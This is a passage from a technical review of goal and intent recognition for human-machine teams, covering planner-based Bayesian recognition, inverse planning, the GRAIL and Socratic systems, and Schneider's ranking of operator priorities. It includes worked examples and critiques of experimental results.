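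The search for "core" went badly because the students only moved between directories and listed files, which could contribute to almost any file search. The program checks only whether some plan could explain the commands, so a very roundabout plan counts as much as a direct one. It also assumes that every command has a purpose, so a single habitual action could lead it to eliminate the true goal. Goldman and colleagues note that operators with nothing else to do often glance at a reading, and Lesh and Etzioni mention computer users who return to their home directory.

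### Using the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used cost to exclude roundabout plans. Their method relies on a planner, which is software that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given starting situation to a given goal. The planner also needs a description of each possible action's requirements, effects and cost. An optimal planner finds a sequence with the lowest total cost.

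The method keeps a goal only if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions may come in between, so the observer need not see every action. The planner calculates the lowest cost of reaching the goal, then checks whether a plan that includes the observed actions in that order can match it.

In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 actions from the starting position. After a few observed actions, only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions in total, so the method drops the other two words. It doesn't need a hand-written list of the ways to build each word.

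In a larger test with about 20 candidate words, observing a tenth of the actions cut the list to 10.3 words on average, and observing half cut it to 2.1. The optimal planner took at least 20 minutes per problem on average. A rough estimate of the plans took a third of a second, and its word lists overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%, depending on how many actions were observed.

A planner could help with the pilot who finds a new way to escape a missile, which a plan-goal graph cannot handle. If the description includes the individual turns and climbs, the planner can combine them into a manoeuvre that no expert listed. Ramírez and Geffner add that a planner can handle someone with two goals at once by planning for both together, which is easier than combining two plans from a library. The description still has to be accurate, and a dogfight does not divide neatly into separate actions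 with definite effects.

The 2009 method also requires the person to be perfectly efficient. In a later example, a person crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations by a slightly indirect path. No optimal plan for any destination fits that path, so the method would rule out all six, including the one the person eventually reaches.

### Turning costs into probabilities

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a likelihood. For each goal *G* and observations *O*, the planner now solves two problems. It finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, c(*G*, *O*), and of the cheapest plan that does not, c(*G*, not *O*). The method assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, at a rate set by a positive number β. A person pursuing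 the goal either takes the observed actions or does not, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. This gives:

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = c(*G*, *O*) − c(*G*, not *O*)

This is a logistic function. The likelihood is 0.5 when the two costs are equal. It approaches 1 when avoiding the observed actions would be much more expensive, and 0 when taking them is a costly detour. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior. Here is the whole calculation for two goals, with β = 1 and equal priors:

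| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the observed actions | 10 | 14 |
| Cheapest plan without them | 12 | 10 |
| Difference, Δ | −2 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 0.881 | 0.018 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.98 | 0.02 |

β expresses how strictly the person keeps to efficient plans. With β = 0.1, goal 1 would have a probability of only 0.58, because someone who cares so little about efficiency might well take a detour. With β = 2, the probability would be above 0.999.

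The comparison with plans that *avoid* the observed actions lets the method separate goals that the 2009 version treats alike. Suppose a person who can move only up, down or sideways on a grid starts by moving up. One possible destination is directly above them, and two others are above and to either side. Moving up is the start of a shortest plan for all three. Someone heading for a destination to the side could have moved sideways first without adding any moves, but someone heading directly above would have needed two extra moves. The values of Δ are therefore 0, −2 and 0 from left to right. With β = 1 and equal priors, the destination directly above gets a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

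The indirect walk no longer eliminates every destination. After six steps, reaching destination A costs about 3.2 more by the observed path than by a route that avoids it, while for C the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, this makes C about 7.5 times as probable as A, but both remain possible. By step 11, the walker's actual destination, E, is clearly the most probable.

The formula considers only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many others are equally good. Ramírez and Geffner give the case of a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which includes the observed actions. The formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although someone choosing among the four at random would take those actions only a quarter of the time.

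### Benchmark results

The 2010 tests covered six domains: spelling words with blocks, moving keys around a grid, delivering packages, attacking computer networks, moving around a campus and preparing meals. The word problems show how much the quality of the planner matters:

| Share of actions observed | Optimal planner: true word among the most probable | Average number of words tied for most probable | Fast planner: true word among the most probable |
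|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.2 | 54% |
| 70% | 100% | 1.3 | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 73% |

(The third column refers to the optimal planner.) With 20 candidate words, each problem required 40 planning runs. The optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes to complete all 40, while the fast planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took under a minute. The fast planner's plans may be longer than necessary, and an extra move or two in either of a word's two plans can change the sign of Δ. A planner that kept improving its plans for up to four minutes did as well as the optimal one on these word problems once 30% of the actions were visible.

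In the other domains, the optimal planner ranked the true goal first or tied for first at least 75% of the time when a tenth of the actions were visible, and every time when half were visible. The fast planner did equally well on the network attacks.

Speed is a more serious problem with teams, because every extra person adds possible actions. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reports that two planner-based recognisers ran out of time more often in scenarios with more people and actions. Library-based methods generally need less computation but can handle fewer kinds of situation.

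In the tests of 2009 and 2010, all the observed behaviour came from computer-generated plans rather than from people. The plans were optimal in most domains, and the recogniser received some of their actions. Every action had a cost of 1, and the recogniser was given this cost. The results therefore show that the method can recover a goal when it has the costs behind the behaviour, but a human teammate's costs are usually unknown.

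### Inverse planning with novice operators

Around the same time, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed a closely related method, Bayesian inverse planning, to explain how people understand one another's actions. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each action's outcomes, and the rewards or penalties. Unlike the states in a hidden Markov model, the situation is visible to the observer, who has to infer the goal.

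For each goal, the observer calculates how good every action is in every situation, and assumes that the person usually chooses the better ones. If one action leaves a remaining cost of 5 and the only alternative leaves 7, the person takes the first with probability 0.88 when β = 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. Unlike Ramírez and Geffner's planner, this method allows for actions with uncertain outcomes. However, Ramírez and Geffner point out that it has to store a value for every combination of action, situation and goal, and needs a complete record of the person's actions.

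Bruni, Schurr and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring trainee intent using low-cost, high-impact cognitive models*, tried using inverse planning to infer both the goals and the priorities of people learning to plan missions for remotely piloted aircraft. First, 42 students, few of them with military experience, each planned 18 missions for two aircraft. They had three or six minutes per mission to assign the aircraft to 10 or 20 targets and draw up routes. Afterwards they described what they had tried to achieve, and their answers yielded 14 priorities.

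The group built three of the most common priorities into the model: using the closest targets, approaching covertly where necessary and avoiding bad weather. These can conflict. For example, the closest target may lie behind a storm, and flying around the storm may take longer. The model treated each finished plan that satisfied at least one of the priorities as a possible goal. It then inferred from the student's actions which goal, and so which priorities, the student was pursuing.

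In a second experiment, 15 other students rated after every mission how important each priority had been. The overall correlation between their ratings and the model's inferences was 0.315 at best, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For individual priorities, it was 0.562 for covertness, 0.365 for using the closest targets and 0.359 for avoiding weather. Bruni and colleagues consider this "a reasonable level of reliability", which is generous, because a correlation of 0.315 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. They also tried five values of β and highlighted the one whose inferences best matched these same ratings. The ratings are themselves an imperfect standard, since people do not always know what influenced their choices.

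The model did better at predicting actions. In a third experiment with eight students, its predictions correlated at up to 0.577 with the judgements of two people who classified each action from video. A model can predict many actions correctly without getting the priorities right, because the closest target is often also clear of bad weather.

Part of the difficulty may be that the model assumed a single goal throughout each mission. A student who started by avoiding storms but stopped doing so when time ran short would not fit that assumption. The model's goals also record only whether a plan stays clear of the weather, so they cannot show how many extra minutes of flying the student would accept to avoid it.

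### When the observer counts the wrong cost

A detour around danger can lead a planner-based recogniser to give the wrong goal a high probability, just as a detour around debris could mislead the drone about its driver's target. Suppose a helicopter pilot is flying to either a fuel depot or a field hospital. The direct route to the depot is 10 kilometres, 6 of them within range of enemy radar. A route to the depot through a valley is hidden from the radar but is 14 kilometres long. The valley is also the shortest way to the hospital, at 10 kilometres, and the next best route there is 12. Neither route to the hospital is within radar range.

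The pilot is going to the depot and turns into the valley to stay hidden. If the recogniser counts only distance, the costs are the same as in the worked example, with the hospital as goal 1. The recogniser therefore gives the hospital a probability of 0.98, although the turn was a rational way for this pilot to reach the depot.

The result changes if the costs include the danger. Suppose each kilometre in radar range is as bad for the pilot as some number of extra kilometres of flying. With β = 1 and equal priors:

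| Extra kilometres equivalent to 1 km in radar range | Cost of the direct route to the depot | Probability that the pilot is going to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.53 |

A cautious pilot would enter the valley on the way to either destination, so a recogniser with the right costs would treat the turn as weak evidence for either one. If the costs were wrong, it would mistakenly favour the hospital until the pilot left the route there, which may be too late to help prepare for refuelling.

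Changing β does not solve the problem. A higher value raises the probability of the wrong answer. Lowering it to 0.1 raises the depot's probability from 0.02 to 0.42, but only because the recogniser now assumes the pilot is careless about distance. The lower value would also make the route weaker evidence of the goal when a pilot really was taking the shortest one.

### Learning from how someone usually behaves

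Another way to avoid wrong assumptions about cost is to learn from examples of the person's behaviour. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a shop to the north-east or an office to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but they always take the one that goes north first, through a park. Today they set off east. A recogniser that assumes only efficient behaviour would rate the two destinations equally likely, whereas one that had learned the habit would predict the office.

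GRAIL uses demonstrations of someone pursuing each goal to learn a *policy* for that goal, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. It then compares each action in new behaviour with the action each policy gives for the same situation. It squares the differences, averages them for each goal and selects the goal with the smallest average. This requires no planning during recognition.

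Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. The other two train the policy against a second program, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. One of these two also learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour.

They tested the method on a small grid and compared it with GRAQL, a recogniser that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed goals and false identifications into a number from 0 to 1:

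| Behaviour on the grid | Goals | Share observed | GRAQL | Best version of GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual choice between equally short routes | 2 | 20–40% | About 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns added | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Unnecessary turns added | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest routes | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Shortest routes | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The largest gain came in a test modelled on the walk through the park. GRAIL had been given demonstrations of the habit it then had to recognise, while GRAQL had not, so the result shows how much knowing the habit helps. GRAIL's advantage was smaller or absent when the behaviour was efficient and there were few goals. The differences in the second and fourth rows are small compared with the variation between runs.

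In another test, a simulated robot arm reached for one of four points, and the recogniser received only 2% of the movement. When noise was added to the arm's actions, GRAIL scored up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO, a recogniser that also learns efficient behaviour by trial and error.

Elhadad and colleagues did not observe any people. They wrote the grid demonstrations themselves, and a trained program controlled the arm. Seven demonstrations per goal were enough for training on the grid, but people vary their routes with the weather, their mood and how late they are. A machine teammate would also need examples of each person pursuing each goal, which may be hard to get for rare situations such as emergencies.

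GRAIL could learn from the helicopter pilot's earlier flights that this pilot often reaches the depot through the valley. It would then no longer treat the turn as strong evidence for the hospital. But if the enemy moved the radar to cover the valley and left the direct route clear, the pilot would presumably switch routes, while the learned policy would still predict the valley. Elhadad and colleagues did not test such changes. A reward function that included exposure to radar might predict the switch, but even the version of GRAIL that also learns rewards uses only the policies to recognise goals.

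## Socratic: inferring each team member's plan in order to coach the team

GRAIL learns from demonstrations how one person usually pursues each goal. Socratic learns something similar about each member of a team and uses it to coach them, without doing any of the work itself. It watches the members, infers what each intends to do next, and interrupts when their intentions are incompatible. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a first step towards helping surgical and rescue teams, which rarely have a human coach present while they work.

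They tested it on two simple two-player computer games. In Movers, Alice and Rob have to carry three boxes to a truck as quickly as possible, and each box is too heavy for either to carry alone. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck have 30 time steps to rescue one person at a city hall, two at a campsite and four at a mall. Either vehicle can handle the first two sites alone, but to reach the mall they have to repair one of two bridges together.

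The players cannot talk and see only part of the map, so they easily lose track of each other. Socratic sees the whole map and every move, and has to infer only each player's intent. Intent here means the player's next destination, such as a box or a bridge, which is only one subgoal in the player's plan.

Which plans work well together depends on the task, so Socratic needs to check more than whether the players have the same destination. In Movers, the players need to agree on a box. In Flood, having one vehicle at the city hall and the other at the campsite divides the work well, while having one vehicle at each bridge wastes time.

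### Learning from partly labelled runs

Socratic models a player with two sets of probabilities. The first is the chance that a player with a given intent takes each action in a given situation. The second is the chance that the player then switches to a different intent. These resemble the emission and transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, except that both also depend on the visible situation.

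To collect examples, the group asked 40 people to play each game four times with a robot teammate, which produced 160 runs per game. The players clicked on their destination whenever it changed, and the website prompted them if they had not clicked for five time steps. They could pick up a box or rescue someone only at the destination they had declared. After each run they watched a replay and corrected any mistakes.

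Labels like these take a lot of effort to collect, so Socratic learned from only 30% of them. Its learning algorithm comes from *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022). Where labels exist, the algorithm counts how often players with each intent took each action. Elsewhere it alternates between estimating intents and estimating probabilities, much as the Baum-Welch algorithm does. The labels also tie each hidden state to a real destination, so the coach can name that destination in a recommendation.

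The algorithm does not assume that the players coordinate well. This matters because a coach needs to recognise when two players are heading for different boxes as well as when they are heading for the same one.

### One decision, step by step

During a game, Socratic infers the intents with the forward-backward procedure. The forward part is the same kind of calculation that the Nevada robot used. The backward part uses later actions to revise estimates of earlier intents. This helps with recorded runs but can't improve the estimate of current intents, because the later actions have not happened yet.

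Suppose two boxes are left in Movers and Alice is equally likely to be heading for either (the numbers in this example are invented). She steps left. From her position, players heading for box 1 do this with probability 0.7, and players heading for box 2 with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by the initial probability of 0.5 gives 0.35 and 0.10, so the probability that she was heading for box 1 is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. Players change their minds at 10% of steps, which lowers the probability that she is now heading for box 1 to 0.72. Rob is almost certainly heading for box 2.

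Socratic then estimates the team's *expected return*, the total reward it will probably collect from now on, for each pair of intents. In Movers every step costs one point, so the return depends on how many steps remain:

| Alice's destination | Rob's destination | Expected steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | 33 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | 41 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | 43 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | 30 |

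These estimates assume that the players keep behaving as the learned model predicts. The 41-step estimate therefore accounts for the chance that Alice or Rob will notice the problem and switch without help.

The most probable pair is box 1 for Alice and box 2 for Rob, and the best pair would save 11 steps over that. Socratic interrupts only if the gain exceeds the penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. For Movers, the group set the penalty at one step and chose a margin of five by trying different values in simulation. The gain of 11 exceeds this threshold of six, so Socratic pauses the game and recommends box 2. If both players had been heading for box 1, the gain would have been only three steps, and Socratic would have let them continue with a slightly worse plan.

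The players must click "Confirm" to resume, but they can ignore the advice. Socratic assumes they accept it with probability 0.9. In the example, it would raise the probability that Alice is heading for box 2 from 0.28 to 0.93, then track her movements.

A weakness of this rule is that it treats the most probable intents as certain. If Alice is already heading for box 2, interrupting her gains nothing. With a probability of 0.72 for box 1, the expected gain is 0.72 × 11 = 7.9 steps, which is enough to justify the interruption. With a probability of 0.51, the expected gain would be 5.6 steps, which is too little, but Socratic would interrupt anyway.

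Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, had tried more cautious rules when they developed the method with simulated teams. Under one rule, the coach stayed silent unless it was confident about the intents. Under another, it interrupted only if the intents that called for an interruption had a combined probability above one half. Neither was clearly better than the simple rule. The best choice depended on the task, the team and the penalty for interrupting, so they recommend simulating a team before choosing a rule for it.

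### Sixty people with a robot teammate

For the main experiment, Seo and colleagues recruited new participants online and analysed 60 of them, 30 with Socratic and 30 without. Each person again played with a robot, so no team had two human members. After one practice run of each game, they played three test runs:

| Measure | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without a coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
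| Average score with Socratic | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |
| Favourable answers about the coach | 77.8% | 57.8% |

The Movers score is 150 minus one point for each step and each interruption. Coached teams therefore finished in about 55 steps and uncoached teams in about 71. Coached teams' scores also varied much less (a standard deviation of 8.4 instead of 21.7), which suggests that Socratic helped most by preventing very bad runs. In Flood, the score is the number of people rescued, out of seven. The group set the penalty for interrupting to zero in Flood, so Socratic intervened whenever doing so was expected to raise the number rescued by more than 0.1.

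Seo and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for Movers and 0.01 for Flood. A simple t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives values that small if it treats the 90 runs in each group as independent, but not if it uses the number of people, which is 30. Each person did three runs, so the runs are not independent. The improvement in Movers is large enough to remain convincing despite this problem, but the improvement in Flood is less certain than its p-value implies.

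The group describes the interventions as minimal, but 3.9 interruptions in 55 steps is one every 14 steps, and more than one for each box. Players seem to have tolerated this in Movers. They were less happy in Flood, where more disagreed than agreed that the advice was timely. One participant complained of wasting moves because a suggestion came late.

The experiment doesn't show how often Socratic inferred the players' intents correctly, because nobody asked the players what they intended. The researchers instead checked the learned model by giving it an intent and simulating what it would do. The simulated player completed the intended job within 20 steps 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood, and only 38% for the campsite. In most of the failures, it completed nothing. These simulations tested how well the model acts on a known intent, so they don't measure how well it recognises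 an unknown one.

The closest thing to a recognition score comes from the 2023 simulations, where the method inferred the right intent at more than 80% of time steps in Movers and Flood, and at around 60% in two other tasks. However, the simulated players followed fixed probabilities, and the method had up to 500 runs to learn from. According to the appendix to the 2025 paper, an empty-handed player's intent is harder to recognise because they could be heading for any box, whereas a player carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck.

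Like the comparison of Ally with a human assistant, the experiment does not show how much the inference contributed. Socratic could see the whole map and the players could not, so any sensible advice from it might have helped. A third group, whose coach recommended a good destination at regular intervals without inferring anything, would have settled this. In the 2023 simulations, a coach that gave the team orders at every step produced the best task results, but lost its advantage once each interruption was penalised. The case for inferring intents is that it lets the coach stay quiet when the team is doing well.

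### Partners that do part of the work

A machine that shares the work can respond to an inferred intent by changing its own plan, without interrupting anyone. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this in a maze with nine jobs at different places. Either partner can do any job by going to it, so the agent should avoid heading for the same one as the person. The agent cannot observe the person's current job directly, so it infers the job from the person's position alone.

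The agent assumes that the person usually takes the best step towards a job and occasionally a random one. When the person finishes a job, it discards the old evidence and runs simulations to predict which job they will choose next. It trained on simulated people with a wide range of behaviour, learning which move is best for each set of probabilities about the person's intent. The group compared it with a simpler agent that treats the most probable job as certain, and varied what each agent knew:

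| Agent | Told the true intent | Infers the intent | Knows nothing about the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with all the probabilities | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Treats the most probable job as certain | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |

The scores are average rewards, with 100 points for each job and 2 points off for each step. Inference raised the simpler agent's score by 8.7 points and the better planner's by only 1.8. The better planner scored higher with no information about the person than the simpler agent did when told the truth. Lin and colleagues take the small gap between the first two columns as evidence that inference can replace explicit feedback. But the third column supports another explanation, that a partner that plans well for uncertainty hardly needs to know the person's intent in this maze. The people were all simulated, and real people may be harder to work around.

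*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) sets out to measure two separate abilities in an agent built on a language model, recognising a partner's job and acting on it. The agent estimates which skill its teammate is carrying out. One version only adds the estimate to the language model's planning prompt, while another uses it to stop a skill the agent has already started when the teammate's behaviour contradicts the agent's assumptions. The tests measure how often the agent then switches to something complementary within three steps, and how often its estimate is right. Because this agent interrupts itself, it mainly risks wasting its own effort, whereas a coach interrupts people and so needs a penalty for interrupting.

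*Learning to Assist* (2026) trains a robot arm on recordings of people and robots assembling things together. The robot learns to respond directly to cues such as an outstretched hand, without using an explicit list of intents. This removes the need to label intents, but it also leaves no named intent that a person could inspect or correct.

### One reward for the whole team

Socratic can rank one pair of intents above another because its designers give it the reward, which the learning algorithm never estimates. Seo and Unhelkar's definition of the task also assumes that every member wants to maximise this same reward. This is reasonable within the games, since the players knew that they were supposed to finish quickly or rescue as many people as possible.

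Under this assumption, members can disagree about which box to move next but never about what matters. Suppose that in Flood the police car is heading for a bridge and the fire truck for the campsite. Socratic estimates that the team will rescue 5.5 more people if they continue and 6.0 if the fire truck joins the police car (again, the numbers are invented), so it recommends that the fire crew go to the bridge. But the crew may have chosen the campsite because the bridge looks unsafe. If they count that danger as equivalent to losing 0.8 of a rescue, going to the bridge is worth only 5.2 to them, less than the 5.5 from continuing. Socratic would have inferred their destination correctly but still treated their caution as a failure to coordinate.

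A human coach would learn something from the crew ignoring advice, but Socratic updates only its estimate of where they are going. It doesn't change the reward or the assumed 0.9 probability that they will accept the next recommendation. Its rule is to interrupt again as long as the calculated gain stays above the threshold, whereas Ally stopped reminding an operator who had declined its help.

Both earlier papers by this group say that the hidden state can include members' "preferences", but in their examples these are preferences for one box or site over another. A designer could add hidden states such as "careful" and "hurried" and label some runs with them. Socratic might then recognise a careful player, but it would still compare the two states by the same reward. In Movers, where only time counts, it would advise the careful player to hurry whenever that saved enough steps.

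Seo and colleagues list tasks with multiple objectives as future work. The surgical teams they hope to help already face such tasks. A surgeon may want to finish quickly to shorten the time under anaesthetic, while the anaesthetist wants to pause until the patient's blood pressure recovers. They agree on the operation and its next step, but a coach would need a way to weigh speed against stability before it could recommend which of them should give way.

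## Operationalized Intent: estimating how an operator ranks priorities

Socratic's designers had to tell it what the team valued. At the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Michael Schneider and his supervisor Michael Miller (not the Christopher Miller who advocates plays) instead wanted software to estimate what an operator values at each point in a mission. *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider and Miller, 2018) proposed a framework for this, which Schneider developed and tested in his dissertation. Two journal articles followed. *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* (Schneider, Engle and Miller, 2022) describes the software that makes the estimates, and *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2023) covers the rankings that the software is meant to reproduce.

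### What earlier systems estimated

Schneider justifies the framework with a review of earlier systems, which he classifies by eight features. These include the type of intent a system estimates, how far ahead it looks, whether it assumes that the person is trained, and whether it allows for the person's intent being wrong for the situation. For the type of intent he uses his labels "what", "how" and "why". His table has 21 entries:

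| Type of intent | Entries |
|---|---|
| What | 13 |
| What and how | 6 |
| How | 1 |
| Why | 1 |

Kelley and colleagues' robot is one of the 13 entries. Schneider marks it and eight others as observing people outside the team. His own framework is for teammates, who can correct the software's mistakes about them.

The number of systems that deal with "how" is less clear. Schneider writes that only two do, but his table gives seven entries that label. The only entry labelled just "how" is about choosing a search engine. It seems to be a mistake, because the paper it cites is about pointing gestures in cars and appears again a few rows down as a "what" system. Four of the other six are associates, including the Pilot's Associate and its helicopter successor.

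Schneider finds that even these systems represent how a task should be done only through the actions they choose. His example is a robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that infers an astronaut's intent. Its model branches into what the astronaut may be doing and may do next, and any preference about how to work is implicit in those branches. Without a separate record of that preference, there is nothing for the astronaut to correct or for other software to use.

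### Quality goals and constraints

In Schneider's Operationalized Intent framework, the operator tells the software what to do, and the software estimates how the operator wants it done. A dedicated program, the intent agent, makes the estimate for one operator and passes it to all the other programs, such as the autopilot and the route planner. If each program made its own estimate, the estimates might differ, and the aircraft could save fuel with its engine settings while wasting it on its route.

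The estimate has two parts, a ranked list of quality goals and a list of constraints. Designers choose the quality goals before the mission, and only their order changes during it. Schneider sets six tests for a useful quality goal:

- At least one agent can do its job differently because of it.
- It means something to the operator.
- Designers can express it in a form that an agent can compute with.
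- It is a matter of degree.
- An agent can sacrifice it when something else matters more.
- The operator can tell it apart from the other goals on the list.

The seemingly obvious candidate "operate safely" fails several of these tests because it is hard to interpret, it overlaps with other goals, and nobody would want an agent to sacrifice it. Schneider splits it into a constraint (never exceed critical limits) and a quality goal (avoid operating outside the normal range). An engine could then run hotter than normal during an escape, but never hot enough to fail.

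Each constraint has one of three statuses. For example, a rule against descending below the minimum safe altitude is *normal* while the aircraft is cruising well above that height, and *enforced* when the rule is stopping an agent from going lower. To land, the operator has to set it to *overridden* so that every agent ignores it. Operators can override soft constraints but not hard ones, such as the engine limit.

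The operator should also be able to see the estimated ranking and change the position of any goal, which answers Schneider's objection to associates. The intent agent doesn't judge the operator's priorities. If a tired pilot puts fuel economy first at a bad moment, the agent should report that fuel economy comes first. Schneider's framework doesn't cover software that criticises the operator.

A ranking gives the order of an operator's priorities but not how much more one matters than another. If manoeuvrability ranks above staying in the area for a long time, the autopilot can use the ranking to decide which to favour, but not how much fuel to burn for it. Schneider accepts that the ranking can be only one of several inputs to an agent's decision.

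### Seven operators and three missions

To test the idea, Schneider needed a list of quality goals for a real job, and chose the control of remotely piloted aircraft. He broke the job down into goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires, working from documents and interviews with pilots. He then attached quality goals to the parts of the job they affect. The result was a list of nine, which included:

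- keeping the target in view ("custody")
- manoeuvrability
- time on station, which means staying in the area for as long as possible
- reaching the target on time
- searching effectively
- keeping open the chance of a second attack
- mission effects

Some of these priorities conflict. Staying on station for a long time requires saving fuel, while fast manoeuvres and a punctual arrival use more. Others matter only in certain phases. For example, effective searching is irrelevant once the operator is attacking a target.

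Seven men from an operational squadron, four pilots and three sensor operators, completed the study at a Michigan Air National Guard base. They had an average of 1,489 flight hours on remotely piloted aircraft. Each flew three simulated missions lasting up to 40 minutes:

| Mission | Start | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a compound | A new airspace restriction threatens the route; an important person drives away and the operator follows; an order comes to strike |
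| 2 | Search an area for targets | A generator fails; the operator strikes one target and supports a crewed aircraft's strike on another; that aircraft is lost and the operator looks for its pilot |
| 3 | Reach a convoy on time from the wrong side of a thunderstorm | An obstruction blocks the convoy; the control link drops out; a firefight starts and the operator has to strike, then track fleeing trucks |

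The experimenters paused each mission five to seven times. At each pause, the operator dragged the nine quality goals into order of importance for that moment. If some goals were irrelevant at the time, the operator could put them at the bottom in any order.

The missions resembled the operators' real work, but the control station was unfamiliar, and they had only about an hour of training on it. On duty, a pilot and a sensor operator share the controls, and an intelligence coordinator supports them. In the study, one person controlled everything, and an experimenter acted as the coordinator. Sensor operators therefore had to do the pilot's job as well, including in the phases that involved supporting troops in combat, which they rarely did in their normal work.

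### Measuring how far two rankings differ

To compare two rankings, Schneider uses a measure he calls *divergence*, a scaled version of a statistic known as Spearman's footrule:

Divergence = 2 × (sum of the differences in rank) / (*n*² − *r*)

Here *n* is the number of goals, and *r* is 1 if *n* is odd and 0 if it is even. The scaling makes the result 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings as different as possible. With four goals, the denominator is 16. Four invented pilots might rank them like this:

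| Quality goal | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C | Pilot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Manoeuvrability | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time on station | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective searching | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Divergence from pilot A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Pilots A and B differ by one place on custody and one on manoeuvrability, so their divergence is 2 × 2 / 16 = 0.25. Pilots A and D rank the priorities in opposite orders, and their differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3 give a divergence of 2 × 8 / 16 = 1.

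Pilots B and C diverge equally from A, although B disagrees with A about what matters most and C only about what matters least. An autopilot would probably behave differently for B than for A, but much the same for C. Schneider saw no evidence for weighting some positions more than others, so he counted every difference in rank equally.

With nine goals, the denominator is 80, and swapping two neighbouring goals gives a divergence of 0.05. Schneider's main threshold is 0.4, the divergence produced by swapping the first and last goals and leaving the rest alone. Two random rankings diverge by 0.67 on average, and by 0.4 or less about 6% of the time. The threshold is his judgement of what counts as a serious difference, since nobody had tested how much disagreement an agent could tolerate.

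Irrelevant goals can raise the measured divergence between operators who don't disagree. If two operators rank the five goals that matter identically and each puts the other four at the bottom in random order, their divergence will average 0.125 and could be as high as 0.2.

### How far the operators agreed

The operators used the whole range of ranks for every goal except custody, which nobody put last. They usually ranked custody, manoeuvrability and mission effects near the top. Time on station came first only once, as might be expected in short missions that began with full tanks. Mission effects stayed high in almost every situation, so Schneider suggests replacing that goal with a more specific one, such as weapon effects.

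Rankings changed during each mission. The two most different rankings that an operator gave within a mission were typically more than 0.4 apart. However, six rankings make 15 pairs, and the most different pair will be some way apart even if the operator's priorities hardly change. The median divergence across all pairs is better evidence of change, and it was significantly above 0.2.

Asking operators to rank the goals twice in the same situation would have helped show how much of the change was just inconsistency. This happened once, by mistake. Schneider doesn't report how far apart that operator's two rankings were, but they must have differed, because he writes that no operator gave the same ranking twice within a mission.

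He then compared different operators in the same situation, at 19 points across the three missions. At 17 of them, the pattern of divergences was significantly different from what random rankings would produce. Agreement was still modest, so he repeated the analysis without the most divergent operator in each mission:

| Divergence between operators | All operators | Without the most divergent operator |
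|---|---|---|
| Significantly above 0.4 | 12 points | 4 points |
| Not significantly different from 0.4 | 5 points | 12 points |
| Significantly below 0.4 | 2 points | 3 points |

Schneider concludes that the operators agreed reasonably well and that, with more training, one model could probably serve everyone in the same role. The table only weakly supports this. Removing the people who disagree will make any group look more united, and the most divergent operator was a different person in each mission, so the disagreement did not come from one unusual person. Failing to find a significant difference from 0.4 also isn't evidence of agreement, particularly with so few people.

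The disagreement is more interesting than Schneider's conclusion suggests. The men came from the same squadron and did the same task in nearly the same situation, yet they ranked the quality goals in noticeably different orders. Some of the difference must be noise from the irrelevant goals and the unfamiliar exercise. But if any of it is real, software could recognise the task correctly and still not identify what each man wanted.

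### From a snapshot of the mission to a ranking

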